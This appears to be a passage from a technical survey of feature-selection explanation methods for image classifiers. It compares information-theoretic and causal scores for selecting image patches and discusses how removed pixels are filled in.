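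The results on correlated data are more mixed. Ellinson and colleagues took real credit-card records, in which many features are correlated, and generated labels from known formulas. Hide&Seek found more of the relevant features than INVASE in the three tasks with a deciding feature. In a task without one, Hide&Seek found 67% of the relevant features, while INVASE found all of them.

The protection is probably even weaker on images. Hide&Seek draws each replacement value independently, so neighbouring pixels form speckle that looks nothing like a pen stroke. A predictor could learn to recognise the speckle and so recover which pixels the selector had kept. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of leakage is possible, but they test for it on tables of numbers, not images. In their experiment on the 3s and 8s, Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently mark the left-hand arcs that turn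 a 3 into an 8, which is where a person would look. Ellinson and colleagues judged this by eye, because nobody knows which pixels the network relied on.

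## Scoring regions by cutting their influence on the output

Mutual information scores a patch by how well it predicts the output, whether or not the classifier uses the patch. A causal score instead measures how the output would change if the classifier could no longer read the patch. Janzing and colleagues developed such a measure for causal graphs in general, and Panda and colleagues later applied it to images. They acknowledged that there is no gold standard for measuring causal influence, but chose this measure because it captures non-linear relationships, which are common in neural networks, and doesn't require knowing what causes the patches themselves.

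### Cutting a wire

Each arrow in the causal graph is like a wire that carries one patch's pixel values to the classifier. If the wire is cut, the classifier still needs an input in place of those values. Janzing and colleagues use a random draw from the patch's marginal distribution, which is the distribution of that patch's contents across all images, regardless of what the other patches show. They choose this distribution because it is all that someone with access only to the cut wire could observe.

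If $S$ contains several patches, each open end gets its own independent draw. Averaging the classifier's output over the draws gives the post-cutting distribution:

$$P_S(y\mid x_R)=\sum_{x'_S}\Big(\prod_{i\in S}P(x'_i)\Big)\,P(y\mid x'_S,x_R).$$

The images themselves keep their usual distribution $P(x)$, and only the output's dependence on them changes. Causal strength is the relative entropy between the original joint distribution of images and outputs and the one after the cut:

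$$\mathfrak{C}_S=D(P\,\|\,P_S)=\sum_x P(x)\sum_y P(y\mid x)\log_2\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P_S(y\mid x_R)}.$$

Suppose a patch is white in 30% of images and black in the others, and the classifier gives "3" a probability of 0.9 when the patch is white and 0.2 when it is black. After the cut, the probability of "3" is $0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.2=0.41$ for every image. The relative entropy between the old and new outputs is 0.76 bits for images with a white patch and 0.14 bits for the others, so the causal strength is $0.3\times0.76+0.7\times0.14=0.33$ bits. If the classifier ignored the patch, the cut would not change the output and the causal strength would be zero, however well the patch predicted the output.

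Cutting an arrow is easy to confuse with ignoring it. Janzing and colleagues explain the difference with a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who also request it more often. To put numbers on this, suppose half of the population is elderly, 80% of the elderly and 20% of the young get vaccinated, and 30% of vaccinated and 40% of unvaccinated elderly people become infected. A researcher who ignores vaccination will find that $0.8\times30+0.2\times40=32\%$ of the elderly become infected. Cutting the arrow means handing out the same number of doses at random. Half of the elderly then get one, and $0.5\times30+0.5\times40=35\%$ of all elderly people become infected.

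For patches, ignoring the arrows from $S$ gives the distribution $P(y\mid x_R)$, which weights the possible contents of $S$ by $P(x_S\mid x_R)$. Cutting the arrows weights them by the marginal distributions instead. The relative entropy between the original distribution and the one obtained by ignoring the arrows is the conditional mutual information $I(X_S;Y\mid X_R)$. Causal strength equals this quantity plus a correction that is zero when the patches vary independently.

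### Shuffling patches between images

Janzing and colleagues simulate a cut by shuffling, which samples from a patch's marginal distribution without requiring anyone to write that distribution down. For images, this means taking a few thousand of them, removing the same patch from each, and randomly redistributing the removed pieces among the images. One then runs the classifier on the altered images and pairs each new output with the original image, not the altered one. These pairs follow the post-cutting distribution. Cutting several patches requires a separate shuffle for each.

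The original method, which was designed for measured data, ends by estimating the relative entropy between two samples. Even in a simple linear model, this estimate had a noticeable bias for some arrows. A classifier makes this step easier because it returns probabilities, which one can average over many pasted-in pieces for each image and put straight into the formula. Even so, with 100 random draws per set, scoring all 211,876 sets of four patches for a single image would take 21 million queries, or about six hours at a thousand queries a second.

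The score also depends on whether patches or single pixels are shuffled. Shuffling a 4 by 4 patch moves its 16 pixels together, so the pasted piece is a real fragment of some digit. Shuffling each pixel separately would produce the same kind of speckle as Hide&Seek.

### The five postulates

Janzing and colleagues justify the measure with five postulates, all of which it satisfies. Applied to patches, they are:

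- Markov condition: if a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without them still fits the data. Once an observer knows the rest of the image, the set adds no information about the output.
- Mutual information: if the whole graph is one arrow from $X$ to $Y$, its strength is $I(X;Y)$.
- Locality: the strength depends only on how the output responds to its direct causes and on how those causes vary together. It doesn't matter why they vary together.
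- Lower bound: the strength of an arrow is at least the conditional mutual information between the patch and the output given the other patches.
- Heredity: if a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every subset of it.

They don't claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy all five. The mutual information postulate is probably the most debatable for explanations, because it makes the strength of a cause depend on how often the cause varies. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a lottery. Winning changes a person's spending enormously, but so few people win that the mutual information between winning and spending is close to zero. Similarly, if a patch is white in one image out of a thousand and fully determines the output, its causal strength is only 0.011 bits.

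Janzing and colleagues considered an alternative, channel capacity, the highest mutual information that any distribution of inputs could produce. Channel capacity would give this patch a score of one full bit. They preferred mutual information because it reflects the variation that actually occurs, and because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from limited data.

### Rival measures

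The best-known rival is the average causal effect. For a patch that is either white or black and an output of 0 or 1, it is

$$P(Y=1\mid do(\text{white}))-P(Y=1\mid do(\text{black})).$$

(Panda and colleagues also report an "average causal effect", but theirs is a different quantity. It compares the probability that the model gives a class when it sees the selected patches with the probability when it sees equally many random ones.)

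Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, took the formula for mutual information and replaced observations with interventions:

$$I(X\to Y)=\sum_x P(x)\sum_y P(y\mid do(x))\log_2\frac{P(y\mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'}P(x')P(y\mid do(x'))}.$$

This is called information flow. A second version also sets the other variables by intervention. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) uses information flow to explain classifiers, in a causal graph where information flow equals mutual information.

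Two classifiers from earlier are enough to distinguish these measures. The first outputs "A" when two independent patches match. The second receives two patches that always share a colour but uses only one of them. Each patch is white or black with equal probability. The table gives the scores in bits, except for the average causal effect, which is a difference in probability.

| Measure | Matching-patches classifier, either patch | Same-colour patches, the one it reads | Same-colour patches, the one it ignores |
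|---|---|---|---|
| Average causal effect | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional mutual information | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Information flow, other patch set | 1 | 1 or 0 | 0 |
| Causal strength | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average causal effect, mutual information and the simple version of information flow all give the matching patches a score of zero. This violates the Markov condition, because the output depends on each patch once the other is fixed. It also violates the lower bound.

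Conditional mutual information assigns zero influence to the patch that the classifier uses, because the other patch already reveals its colour. But the classifier ignores the other patch, which therefore has no arrow to the output and is irrelevant by locality. The mutual information postulate then requires the used patch to have an influence of 1 bit.

Information flow, measured while setting the other patch, violates locality because the score can differ even when the classifier and the images are the same. If a common cause gives both patches their colour, setting the ignored patch leaves the patch the classifier uses free to vary, and the score is 1 bit. If the ignored patch determines the colour of the used patch, setting it fixes both, and the score is 0.

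### Cutting several wires at once

*Geometric robustness theory and biological networks* (Ay and Krakauer, 2007) introduces another measure, called information flow. For a single arrow, it is identical to causal strength. When several arrows are cut, however, Ay and Krakauer feed the open ends with a draw from their joint distribution, so the replacement values vary together as the originals did.

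Joint and independent draws give different results when two patches always share a colour, white or black with even odds, and the classifier outputs "A" if they match. On real images the output is always "A". Cutting one arrow makes the colours that reach the classifier match only half the time, so each arrow has a strength of 1 bit. Cutting both arrows and feeding them a joint draw keeps the colours the same, so the output stays "A" and the pair has zero strength. This violates heredity, because each arrow alone has 1 bit. Independent draws give the pair a strength of 1 bit.

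Janzing and colleagues imagine a separate attacker cutting each wire, with no way to coordinate. This makes sense for a circuit but is less natural for a photograph. If two neighbouring patches each contain half an eye, independent draws could replace them with half a wheel and a piece of sky. The mismatch might then affect the classifier's output as much as the missing eye does. Taking both replacements from the same image would avoid this, but heredity would be lost.

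Independent draws can also make a set's score fall when a patch is added to it. If the two same-colour patches are white in 90% of images, cutting one wire has a strength of 0.47 bits. Cutting both leaves them matching with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, so the pair has a strength of only $\log_2(1/0.82)=0.29$ bits. The score can't fall in this way when the patches themselves vary independently.

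Redundancy can have the opposite effect. Suppose that three patches always share one of two equally likely colours, and the classifier outputs the majority colour. Cutting any one wire changes nothing, because the other two patches still form a majority, so every patch scores zero when $k=1$. Cutting two wires has a strength of 0.42 bits, and cutting all three has a strength of 1 bit. A large object probably provides a lot of redundant evidence, so the causal score may barely distinguish between the candidate sets when $k$ is small.

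So one can't find the causal strength of a set by adding its members' strengths. In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021) accept that causal strength doesn't divide an effect among its causes, and say it was never meant to. They argue that different notions of causal influence coexist for good reasons, since each formalises a different idea of what influence is.

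### The score for a single image

Causal strength is an average over images, but an explanation concerns one image. The formula for the average already contains a score for each image $x$:

$$c_S(x)=D\big(P(Y\mid x)\,\|\,P_S(Y\mid x_R)\big).$$

This score is the relative entropy between the model's output on the image and its averaged output after the cut, with the rest of the image held fixed. It measures how different the output would be if the patch had its usual range of contents instead of what it shows here. For a single patch, Schamberg and colleagues call it the specific controlled direct effect, and they prove that its average over the joint distribution of the inputs is the causal strength.

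In the example with the 30% white patch, the score is 0.76 bits for an image where the patch is white and 0.14 bits for one where it is black. The gap is far larger for the patch that is white in one of a thousand images, which scores 10 bits in that image and 0.0014 bits in the others. The average of 0.011 bits is therefore a poor measure of how much the patch matters in the one image where it is white.

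Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) derive another version for robots in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*. They hold the situation fixed but still average over the robot's possible actions, because they want to know whether the arm could move an object from its current position, not whether a particular action did. Applied to the 30% white patch, their version would give 0.33 bits for every image, which measures how sensitive the classifier is to that location. To explain one output, it seems better to use the patch's actual contents, as Schamberg and colleagues do.

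A score based on the change in entropy would be less suitable. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) studies a causal measure of this kind, which compares the uncertainty about an outcome before and after an intervention. An example from Schamberg and colleagues shows how such a score can miss an effect in a single case. Suppose a patch is white in one image out of seven, and the probability of "3" is 0.8 when it is white and 0.1 when it is black, which averages to 0.2. In an image with a white patch, cutting the patch's influence lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2. The entropy is the same at both values, so the change in entropy is zero, while the relative entropy is 1.2 bits.

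Relative entropy has two weaknesses of its own. It is never negative, so a high score doesn't show whether the patch supports the model's answer or counts against it. If the model gives "3" a probability of 0.6, and cutting the patch's influence would raise this to 0.9, the patch counts against "3" but still scores 0.45 bits. And because relative entropy compares the output with an average, a patch can score zero even though changing it would change the output. Suppose a patch is black, grey or white equally often, and the probability of "3" is 0, 0.5 or 1 respectively. A grey patch then scores zero, since the average is also 0.5, but painting it black or white would change the probability to 0 or 1.

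### Inputs that never occur

The post-cutting distribution depends on how the model responds to combinations of patches that may never appear together in a real image. Janzing and colleagues (2013) assume that the response to every combination is defined, but they point out that observational data can't reveal the response to combinations that never occur, even if the causal graph is known.

An example from Ay and Polani shows how much this matters. Suppose again that two patches always share a colour, with each of the two colours equally likely. One classifier always copies the first patch's colour. Another copies it when the patches match but answers at random when they differ. Both classifiers give the same output on every real image. In the classifier that always copies, the first patch has a causal strength of 1 bit and the second has none. In the other, each patch has 0.42 bits, because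 changing either one can make the answer random.

Pasting in a patch of the other colour and running the model a few times would show which case holds. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) raises a broader doubt about measures based on interventions. An intervention perturbs the system, so it is unclear how far the result describes the system when left alone. Editing an image doesn't alter the classifier, but the classifier returns probabilities even for an image with half a wheel where an eye should be, and those probabilities may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary photographs.

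## When the causal and correlational scores agree

Conditional mutual information depends only on combinations of patches that occur in real images. A method that used it in place of causal strength would not have to test the classifier on unrealistic images, such as one with half a wheel where an eye should be. Whether this substitution is valid depends on how the patches vary together.

### From causal strength to conditional mutual information

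Cutting the arrows from $S$ gives $P_S(y\mid x_R)$, while ignoring them gives $P(y\mid x_R)$. Inserting the second distribution into the logarithm splits causal strength into two parts:

$$\mathfrak{C}_S=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\log_2\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x_R)}+\sum_{x_R,y}P(x_R,y)\log_2\frac{P(y\mid x_R)}{P_S(y\mid x_R)}$$

$$=I(X_S;Y\mid X_R)+D\big(P(Y\mid X_R)\,\|\,P_S(Y\mid X_R)\big).$$

Janzing and colleagues prove this for a single arrow and prove a more general version for any set of arrows. The relative entropy at the end is a correction that can't be negative, so causal strength satisfies the lower-bound postulate.

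The correction is zero when cutting and ignoring give the same weights to the possible contents of $S$, that is, when

$$P(x_S\mid x_R)=\prod_{i\in S}P(x_i).$$

For the causal and correlational scores to agree, $S$ must be independent of $R$, and the patches inside $S$ must be independent of one another. The second condition fails when two patches in $S$ always share a colour. If the classifier checks whether they match, the pair has a causal strength of 1 bit, but both kinds of mutual information are zero because the output never varies. Ay and Krakauer's joint draws would make the second condition unnecessary.

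Independence is sufficient for the correction to vanish, but not necessary. The correction also vanishes if the classifier ignores $S$, because every term is then zero regardless of the weights.

### From conditional to plain mutual information

The chain rule gives two ways to write the information that $S$ provides about the rest and the output together:

$$I(X_S;X_R)+I(X_S;Y\mid X_R)=I(X_S;Y)+I(X_S;X_R\mid Y).$$

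Rearranged, this gives the gap between the conditional score and the one that L2X uses:

$$I(X_S;Y\mid X_R)-I(X_S;Y)=I(X_S;X_R\mid Y)-I(X_S;X_R).$$

*Limits on Inferring T-cell Specificity from Partial Information* (2024), a study of immune cells, uses the same relation and calls the gap interaction information. The gap is negative when redundancy dominates, because $R$ already provides what $S$ would add, and positive when synergy dominates, because $S$ and $R$ are more informative together than separately. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) points out that interaction information alone can't distinguish redundancy from synergy.

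A gap of zero between conditional and unconditional mutual information may just mean that redundancy and synergy cancel. Suppose two patches always share one of two equally likely colours, and each is independently plain or striped with equal probability. A four-class classifier reports the colour, which it reads from the first patch, and whether the textures match. The first patch's mutual information with the output is 1 bit, both with and without conditioning on the second patch. The shared colour lowers the conditional score by 1 bit, and the texture comparison raises it by 1 bit. Both scores are below the first patch's causal strength, which is 2 bits.

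If $S$ and $R$ are independent, $I(X_S;X_R)$ is zero and the gap is $I(X_S;X_R\mid Y)$, which can't be negative. It can be positive, because independent causes usually become dependent once their effect is known. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues illustrate this in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* with a classifier that uses a painting's beauty and historical value to predict whether it will sell. If a painting sold and has no historical value, it is probably beautiful.

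Suppose that half of the paintings are beautiful, half have historical value, and a painting sells if it has either quality. Knowing whether a painting is beautiful gives 0.31 bits of information about whether it sells, or 0.5 bits if we already know whether it has historical value. The difference of 0.19 bits is the information that the two qualities give about each other once we know whether the painting sold.

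For a classifier with only two classes, this interaction is almost unavoidable. Suppose that $S$ and $R$ are independent within each class, and let $p$ be the probability of class 1. Then

$$P(x_S,x_R)-P(x_S)P(x_R)=p(1-p)\,\big[P(x_S\mid 1)-P(x_S\mid 2)\big]\big[P(x_R\mid 1)-P(x_R\mid 2)\big].$$

If $S$ and $R$ are also independent overall, the left-hand side is zero, so one of the brackets must be zero for all values. Without interaction, that part of the image gives no information about the output, either alone or in combination with the other part. So with independent patches and two classes, the two kinds of mutual information are equal only if the classifier ignores $S$ or ignores $R$. Panda and colleagues test their method only on pairs of classes, such as 3s and 8s or birds and trucks. The scores can still select the same patches when their values differ, but they are not guaranteed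 to.

Moving from causal strength to conditional mutual information relies on these assumptions:

- The classifier gives an output for every combination of patches, including combinations that never occur. Neural networks do.
- The selected set is independent of the rest.
- The patches inside the selected set are independent of one another.
- The selected set is the same for every image.

The step to plain mutual information also requires that $S$ and $R$ remain independent once the output is known. Janzing and colleagues further assume that no hidden variable influences several of the observed ones. A photograph violates this assumption because one object affects many patches. The violation doesn't matter here, since the object can influence the output only through the patches, and causal strength depends only on how the patches vary together.

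### Keeping the best set or leaving the worst rest

For a fixed classifier, the information in the whole image is constant, and it equals $I(X_R;Y)+I(X_S;Y\mid X_R)$. Maximising the conditional score therefore means minimising $I(X_R;Y)$, the information in the patches left behind. L2X maximises the information in the patches it keeps. Panda and colleagues write the same goal in terms of entropy:

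$$I(X_S;Y\mid X_R)=H(Y\mid X_R)-H(Y\mid X).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the selection, so the best set is the one whose removal leaves an observer most uncertain about the output.

The difference is easiest to see when either of two patches in an image alone would identify the class. L2X can select just one of them, but the conditional score stays at zero until the selection includes both.

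### Three small classifiers

The classifier reads only patch A, which is black or white with equal probability. Patch B is a noisy copy of A that differs in colour with probability $e$. Scores are in bits.

| $e$ | Patch | Mutual information | Conditional mutual information | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | A | 1 | 0.469 | 1 |
| 0.1 | B | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
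| 0.5 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $e=0.5$ the patches are independent and all three scores agree. At $e=0.1$, someone who sees B can predict the output with 90% confidence, whereas cutting A's wire makes both outputs equally likely. The relative entropy between those two distributions is 0.531 bits, which is exactly the difference between A's causal strength and its conditional score. At $e=0$ this difference equals all of A's causal strength.

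All three scores still rank A above B unless the copy is perfect. No patch can predict the output better than a patch that fully determines it, so L2X selects the right patch here. Correlation becomes more misleading when the classifier combines several patches. Suppose that it outputs the majority colour of three independent patches and ignores a fourth, which matches that majority 95% of the time. The fourth patch has 0.714 bits of mutual information with the output, compared with 0.189 for each of the others, so it is the best single patch by that criterion. Its conditional score and causal strength are both zero, while each patch that the classifier uses has a conditional score of 0.143 bits and a causal strength of 0.5 bits.

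In the exclusive-or case, A and B are independent, each is equally likely to take either of its two values, and the output indicates whether they differ. This is the matching-patches classifier with its classes renamed. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) describes a similar case, in which a feature that is pure noise makes it possible to decode the information in another feature.

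The classifier's four classes indicate whether A and B differ and the colour of a third independent patch, C, which is white in 10% of images.

| Classifier | Patch | Mutual information | Conditional mutual information | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or | A or B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four classes | A or B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four classes | C | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

With $k=1$, mutual information selects C, while the other two scores select A or B. The classifier uses all three patches and none is a copy of another, so interaction alone causes the disagreement.

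Raising $k$ to 2 doesn't resolve the disagreement. Mutual information now favours A and B, with 1 bit compared with 0.469 for A and C. The conditional score and causal strength favour A and C (or B and C), with 1.469 bits compared with 1 for A and B. Removing A and C leaves only B, which is useless by itself.

If black replaces the missing patch, the classifier outputs the original class from A and B in 90% of images, but from A and C in only 50%. Post-hoc accuracy is higher for sets that are informative alone, so L2X's criterion scores better than the causal one in this example.

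### What is left after assuming independence

When patches are independent, observing the contents of $S$ reveals nothing about $R$, so

$$P(Y\mid x_S)=P(Y\mid do(x_S)).$$

L2X's score then also measures the effect of an intervention. For the same reason, information flow equals mutual information in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' model. Tan (2025), in *Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers*, derives conditional mutual information from a causal graph of the same shape. Both scores are causal under this assumption, but plain mutual information averages over the rest of the image, while conditional mutual information holds it fixed.

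Arguments for causal scoring, including Tan's, usually start from correlated inputs, where a patch that the classifier ignores can still have mutual information with the output. This can't happen if $S$ and $R$ are independent, so the independence assumption that makes the causal score easier to compute also removes the problem that motivated it. Any remaining advantage over L2X has to come from interactions such as the exclusive or.

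One could defend the conditional score without assuming independence. It gives zero to any set that the classifier ignores entirely, including B in the noisy-copy example for every $e$. This is an advantage over mutual information, even though the score no longer equals causal strength.

Unfortunately, the protection doesn't extend to mixed sets. Suppose that the classifier reports the colours of A and C, where A is white half the time and C is white in 10% of images. It ignores B, which copies A with a 10% error rate. With $k=2$ the scores are:

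| Selected patches | Mutual information | Conditional mutual information | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1.469 | 0.938 | 1.469 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The conditional score selects A and B, although the classifier ignores B, because an observer could guess A from B if B were left unselected. Mutual information and causal strength both select the two patches that the classifier uses. So on correlated images, a method that maximises conditional mutual information can select a patch that the classifier ignores. The method was meant to prevent this mistake, and L2X would not make it in this case.

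### Sets that change from image to image

All of these identities concern a fixed $S$, which a selector doesn't have. The split of causal strength does have a version for single images:

$$c_S(x)=D\big(P(Y\mid x)\,\|\,P(Y\mid x_R)\big)+\sum_yP(y\mid x)\log_2\frac{P(y\mid x_R)}{P_S(y\mid x_R)}.$$

If the patches are independent, the sum is zero for every image, so the causal and conditional scores still agree. If they aren't, the sum can be negative. In the noisy-copy example with $e=0.1$, patch A has a causal score of 1 bit in every image. Its conditional score is 0.15 bits when B matches it and 3.32 bits when B doesn't. The conditional score averages 0.469 bits across images, but for a single image it mostly reflects how surprising A is given B.

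Choosing a set for each image can also score higher than using any fixed set. Suppose that the output copies patch A when a third patch is white and patch B when it is black. All three patches are independent and equally likely to be black or white. No single fixed patch has a conditional score above 0.5 bits, but a selector that picks whichever patch the output copies gets 1 bit in every image. The average score of a selector therefore isn't the conditional mutual information of any one set.

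Selection also creates dependence where there was none. Suppose two independent patches are each black or white with equal probability, and a selector picks a white patch whenever there is one. The other patch is then certain to be black if the selected patch is black, but has only a two-thirds chance of being black if the selected patch is white. A predictor trained on this selector's output would therefore learn from the selector's choices as well as from the pixels, which is also how encoding enters L2X.

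### How independent are image patches?

Panda and colleagues assume that pixels depend only on other pixels in the same patch. This is implausible when a pen stroke crosses from one patch into the next. The assumption also depends on where the grid lines fall, since moving the grid by two pixels would put some pixels assumed to be dependent into different patches without changing the images.

Masked autoencoders provide direct evidence that image patches are not independent. These networks learn to fill in missing patches, and the visible patches would not help them do this if patches were independent. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) hides about 75% of the patches in each image, chosen at random, and trains a network to reconstruct them. It hides so many because a network can otherwise recover a missing patch from its neighbours with little understanding of the scene.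 *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) similarly says that when a network succeeds at this task, its representation of each patch holds information about other patches.

Two groups of physicists and chemists have estimated how much information one region of an image gives about the rest. Lu, Kanász-Nagy and colleagues (2021), in *Tensor networks and efficient descriptions of classical data*, studied MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which supply most of the images in this field's small experiments. For all three, the mutual information between a central square and its surroundings at first grew in proportion to the length of the square's side. For MNIST, the mutual information between the top and bottom of the image levelled off as the dividing line moved towards the middle, which suggests that most of the dependence is near the boundary. It didn't level off for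 the other two data sets, so their dependence probably reaches further.

Convy, Huggins and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Scaling for Tensor Network Machine Learning*, found a similar pattern for small photographs, using squares from a single pixel up to 26 by 26. The absolute numbers are uncertain, because a simple Gaussian model fitted to the same images implied about five times as much mutual information as their main method. They concluded that the main method had severely underestimated it.

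If shared information grows with the side of a square while the number of pixels grows with its area, doubling the side halves the shared information per pixel. Larger patches would then be closer to independent than the small 4 by 4 patches in these experiments. The main exception is patches at the edge of an MNIST image, where the pixels are nearly always black. These patches are nearly independent of the others because they hardly vary, but for the same reason they explain almost nothing about the classifier's output.

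Redundant evidence about the class is enough to rule out independence even without measuring the pixels' dependence directly. Let $T$ be the true class. The identity for the gap, with $T$ in place of the output, implies

$$I(X_S;X_R)\ge I(X_S;T)+I(X_R;T)-H(T).$$

A classifier identified the CIFAR-10 class with 94.6% accuracy from Vandenhirtz and Vogt's evenly spaced grid of 20% of the pixels. With ten equally common classes, that accuracy requires at least 2.85 of the possible 3.32 bits of information about the class. A second grid, made of pixels next to those in the first, would presumably do about as well. If so, the two grids share at least $2.85+2.85-3.32\approx2.4$ bits, although they have no pixel in common. The grids are scattered pixels, not square patches, but two patches that each identify the class would have to be dependent for the same reason.

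### Independence by construction

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing patches with factors that are independent from the start. They train a generative model, a network that turns a short list of random numbers into an image. Some of these numbers, $\alpha$, are supposed to affect the classifier's output, while the others, $\beta$, capture the remaining variation between images. The model draws every number independently from a standard normal distribution, feeds them all to the generator $g$, and passes the resulting image to the classifier. Training maximises

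$$I(\alpha;Y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{D}\big(p(g(\alpha,\beta)),p(X)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ measures how closely the generated images resemble the real ones and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The resemblance term matters because, without it, the factors could describe images that never occur. To estimate the mutual information at each training step on MNIST, they draw 100 values of $\alpha$, combine each with 25 values of $\beta$, and average the classifier's probabilities.

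*Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* chooses the number of factors in stages. It first adds $\beta$ factors, with no causal term, until the images stop improving. It then converts these into $\alpha$ factors one at a time until the causal term stops rising. For a classifier of 3s and 8s, this gave one $\alpha$ and seven $\beta$ factors. Changing $\alpha$ turned a 3 into an 8, while changing the $\beta$ factors altered features such as slant and stroke thickness without changing the class.

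$\alpha$ and $\beta$ can be independent and still interact in their effect on $Y$, so they could have maximised $I(\alpha;Y\mid\beta)$ instead, which is larger than $I(\alpha;Y)$ by $I(\alpha;\beta\mid Y)$. They preferred the unconditional score partly because maximising the conditional one encourages such interactions, and there is no particular reason to expect them in learned factors. The choice should matter little in a successful run, since the two scores are equal if the classifier's output doesn't depend on $\beta$ at all.

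Their experiment on T-shirts, dresses and coats suggests that this is roughly what happened. Each $\beta$ factor had little information flow to the output. That alone would not rule out an interaction, since neither input of an exclusive-or has any information flow by itself. But they also replaced one factor at a time with a random value, leaving the others unchanged, which would reveal an exclusive-or. Replacing an $\alpha$ factor lowered the classifier's accuracy substantially, while replacing a $\beta$ factor hardly changed it.

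The independence is exact only for the numbers the model samples. How well the conclusions apply to real photographs depends on how closely the generator imitates them, and 28 by 28 images are easy for a small network to imitate. The method also needs the classifier's gradients, which a true black box doesn't provide. It returns a factor such as "closes the loops of a 3", which may alter pixels in several parts of the image at once, so it doesn't identify which four patches to select.

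## What replaces the removed pixels

All of these scores compare the classifier's output on the full image with its output when some pixels are missing. The missing pixels still need some value, so a method really computes an average over possible contents. If $K$ is the part of the image it keeps and $M$ is the part it masks, the average is

$$v(y)=\sum_{x'_M}q(x'_M)\,P(y\mid x_K,x'_M),$$

and choosing a fill-in means choosing the distribution $q$. A grey square puts all of the weight on one value. Pasting in the same region from randomly chosen images makes $q$ the marginal distribution $P(x'_M)$, and the average is then $P(y\mid do(x_K))$. Generating content that fits the visible part makes $q$ the conditional distribution $P(x'_M\mid x_K)$, and the average is then $P(y\mid x_K)$. Two methods can therefore use the same relative-entropy formula and still differ in kind, one causal and the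 other correlational, purely because of the fill-in. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat the constant fill-in as a limiting case of the marginal one.

### One patch, four fill-ins

Suppose a classifier of 3s and 8s relies on a patch on the left, where an 8 has a stroke and a 3 has a gap. It gives "3" a probability of 0.95 when the patch is black and 0.05 when the patch is white. The patch is black in half of all images and white in the other half. In one image of a 3, the patch is black, and its probability of being black given the rest of the image is 0.9. The table gives the classifier's output after each replacement and its relative entropy from the original output.

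| Fill-in | Probability of "3" | Score in bits | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.95 | 0 | What if this patch were black? |
| White | 0.05 | 3.82 | What if this patch were white? |
| Marginal | 0.50 | 0.71 | What if this patch had its usual range of contents? |
| Conditional | 0.86 | 0.06 | What would someone who saw only the rest expect the output to be? |

Each constant defines a valid causal question, but only about one arbitrary alternative. Black is an especially poor choice here because the gap that makes the digit a 3 is already black, so a method that scores patches by blacking them out can never select it. Selectors for MNIST, including causal ones, often fill with zeros anyway. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) object in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* that filling with zeros limits L2X to simple images with a static background, since a black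 square in a photograph is itself a visible object.

Blurring a region tests whether the output depends on its fine detail. *Hide and Seek* (2026), a concept-based method unrelated to Ellinson and colleagues' Hide&Seek, lists blur among several fill-ins and notes that it largely preserves a region's average colour. If a classifier recognises oranges by their colour, blurring the orange removes almost nothing the classifier uses. Colour from outside the region can also bleed in at the edges, because the method blurs the whole image before cutting out the part it needs. *Hide and Seek* also includes the alternative of blurring random noise instead of the image, which leaves neither the original colour nor visible static.

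### Marginal or conditional

The argument over the last two rows of the table has mostly concerned Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features by averaging what each feature adds to every possible set of the others. SHAP, a popular program for computing them, defined missing features through the conditional distribution but, for convenience, treated the features as independent and used the marginal distribution instead. Janzing and colleagues argue in their 2019 paper on feature relevance that the marginal distribution is the right definition. They reason that, because the inputs cause the output, dropping some features means setting the others and letting the dropped ones vary as they usually do, which is the marginal fill-in.

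With conditional fill-in, a feature that the model never reads can get credit. For the two patches that always share a colour, the ignored patch gets exactly half of the total. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for the milder case of partial correlation. Take two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and a model $f=\beta x_2$ that ignores the first. The conditional Shapley values are

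$$\phi_1=\tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta x_1,\qquad \phi_2=\beta x_2-\tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta x_1.$$

With $\rho=0.8$, $\beta=1$ and both features equal to 1, the feature the model ignores gets 0.4 and the feature it uses gets 0.6. Rozenfeld also explains the 0.4. For two features, the conditional values are an average over two causal assumptions, that the first feature causes the second and that the second causes the first. Both assumptions are false when the features merely share a cause.

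The main objection to marginal fill-in, as to causal strength, is that it depends on inputs that never occur. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe a data set whose third feature is always the product of the first two. If the first two are 2 and 3, the third must be 6, but a marginal draw will almost never be 6. Relying on the model's outputs for such inputs also makes cheating possible. Earlier researchers whom they cite built models that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones that the explanation method generates.

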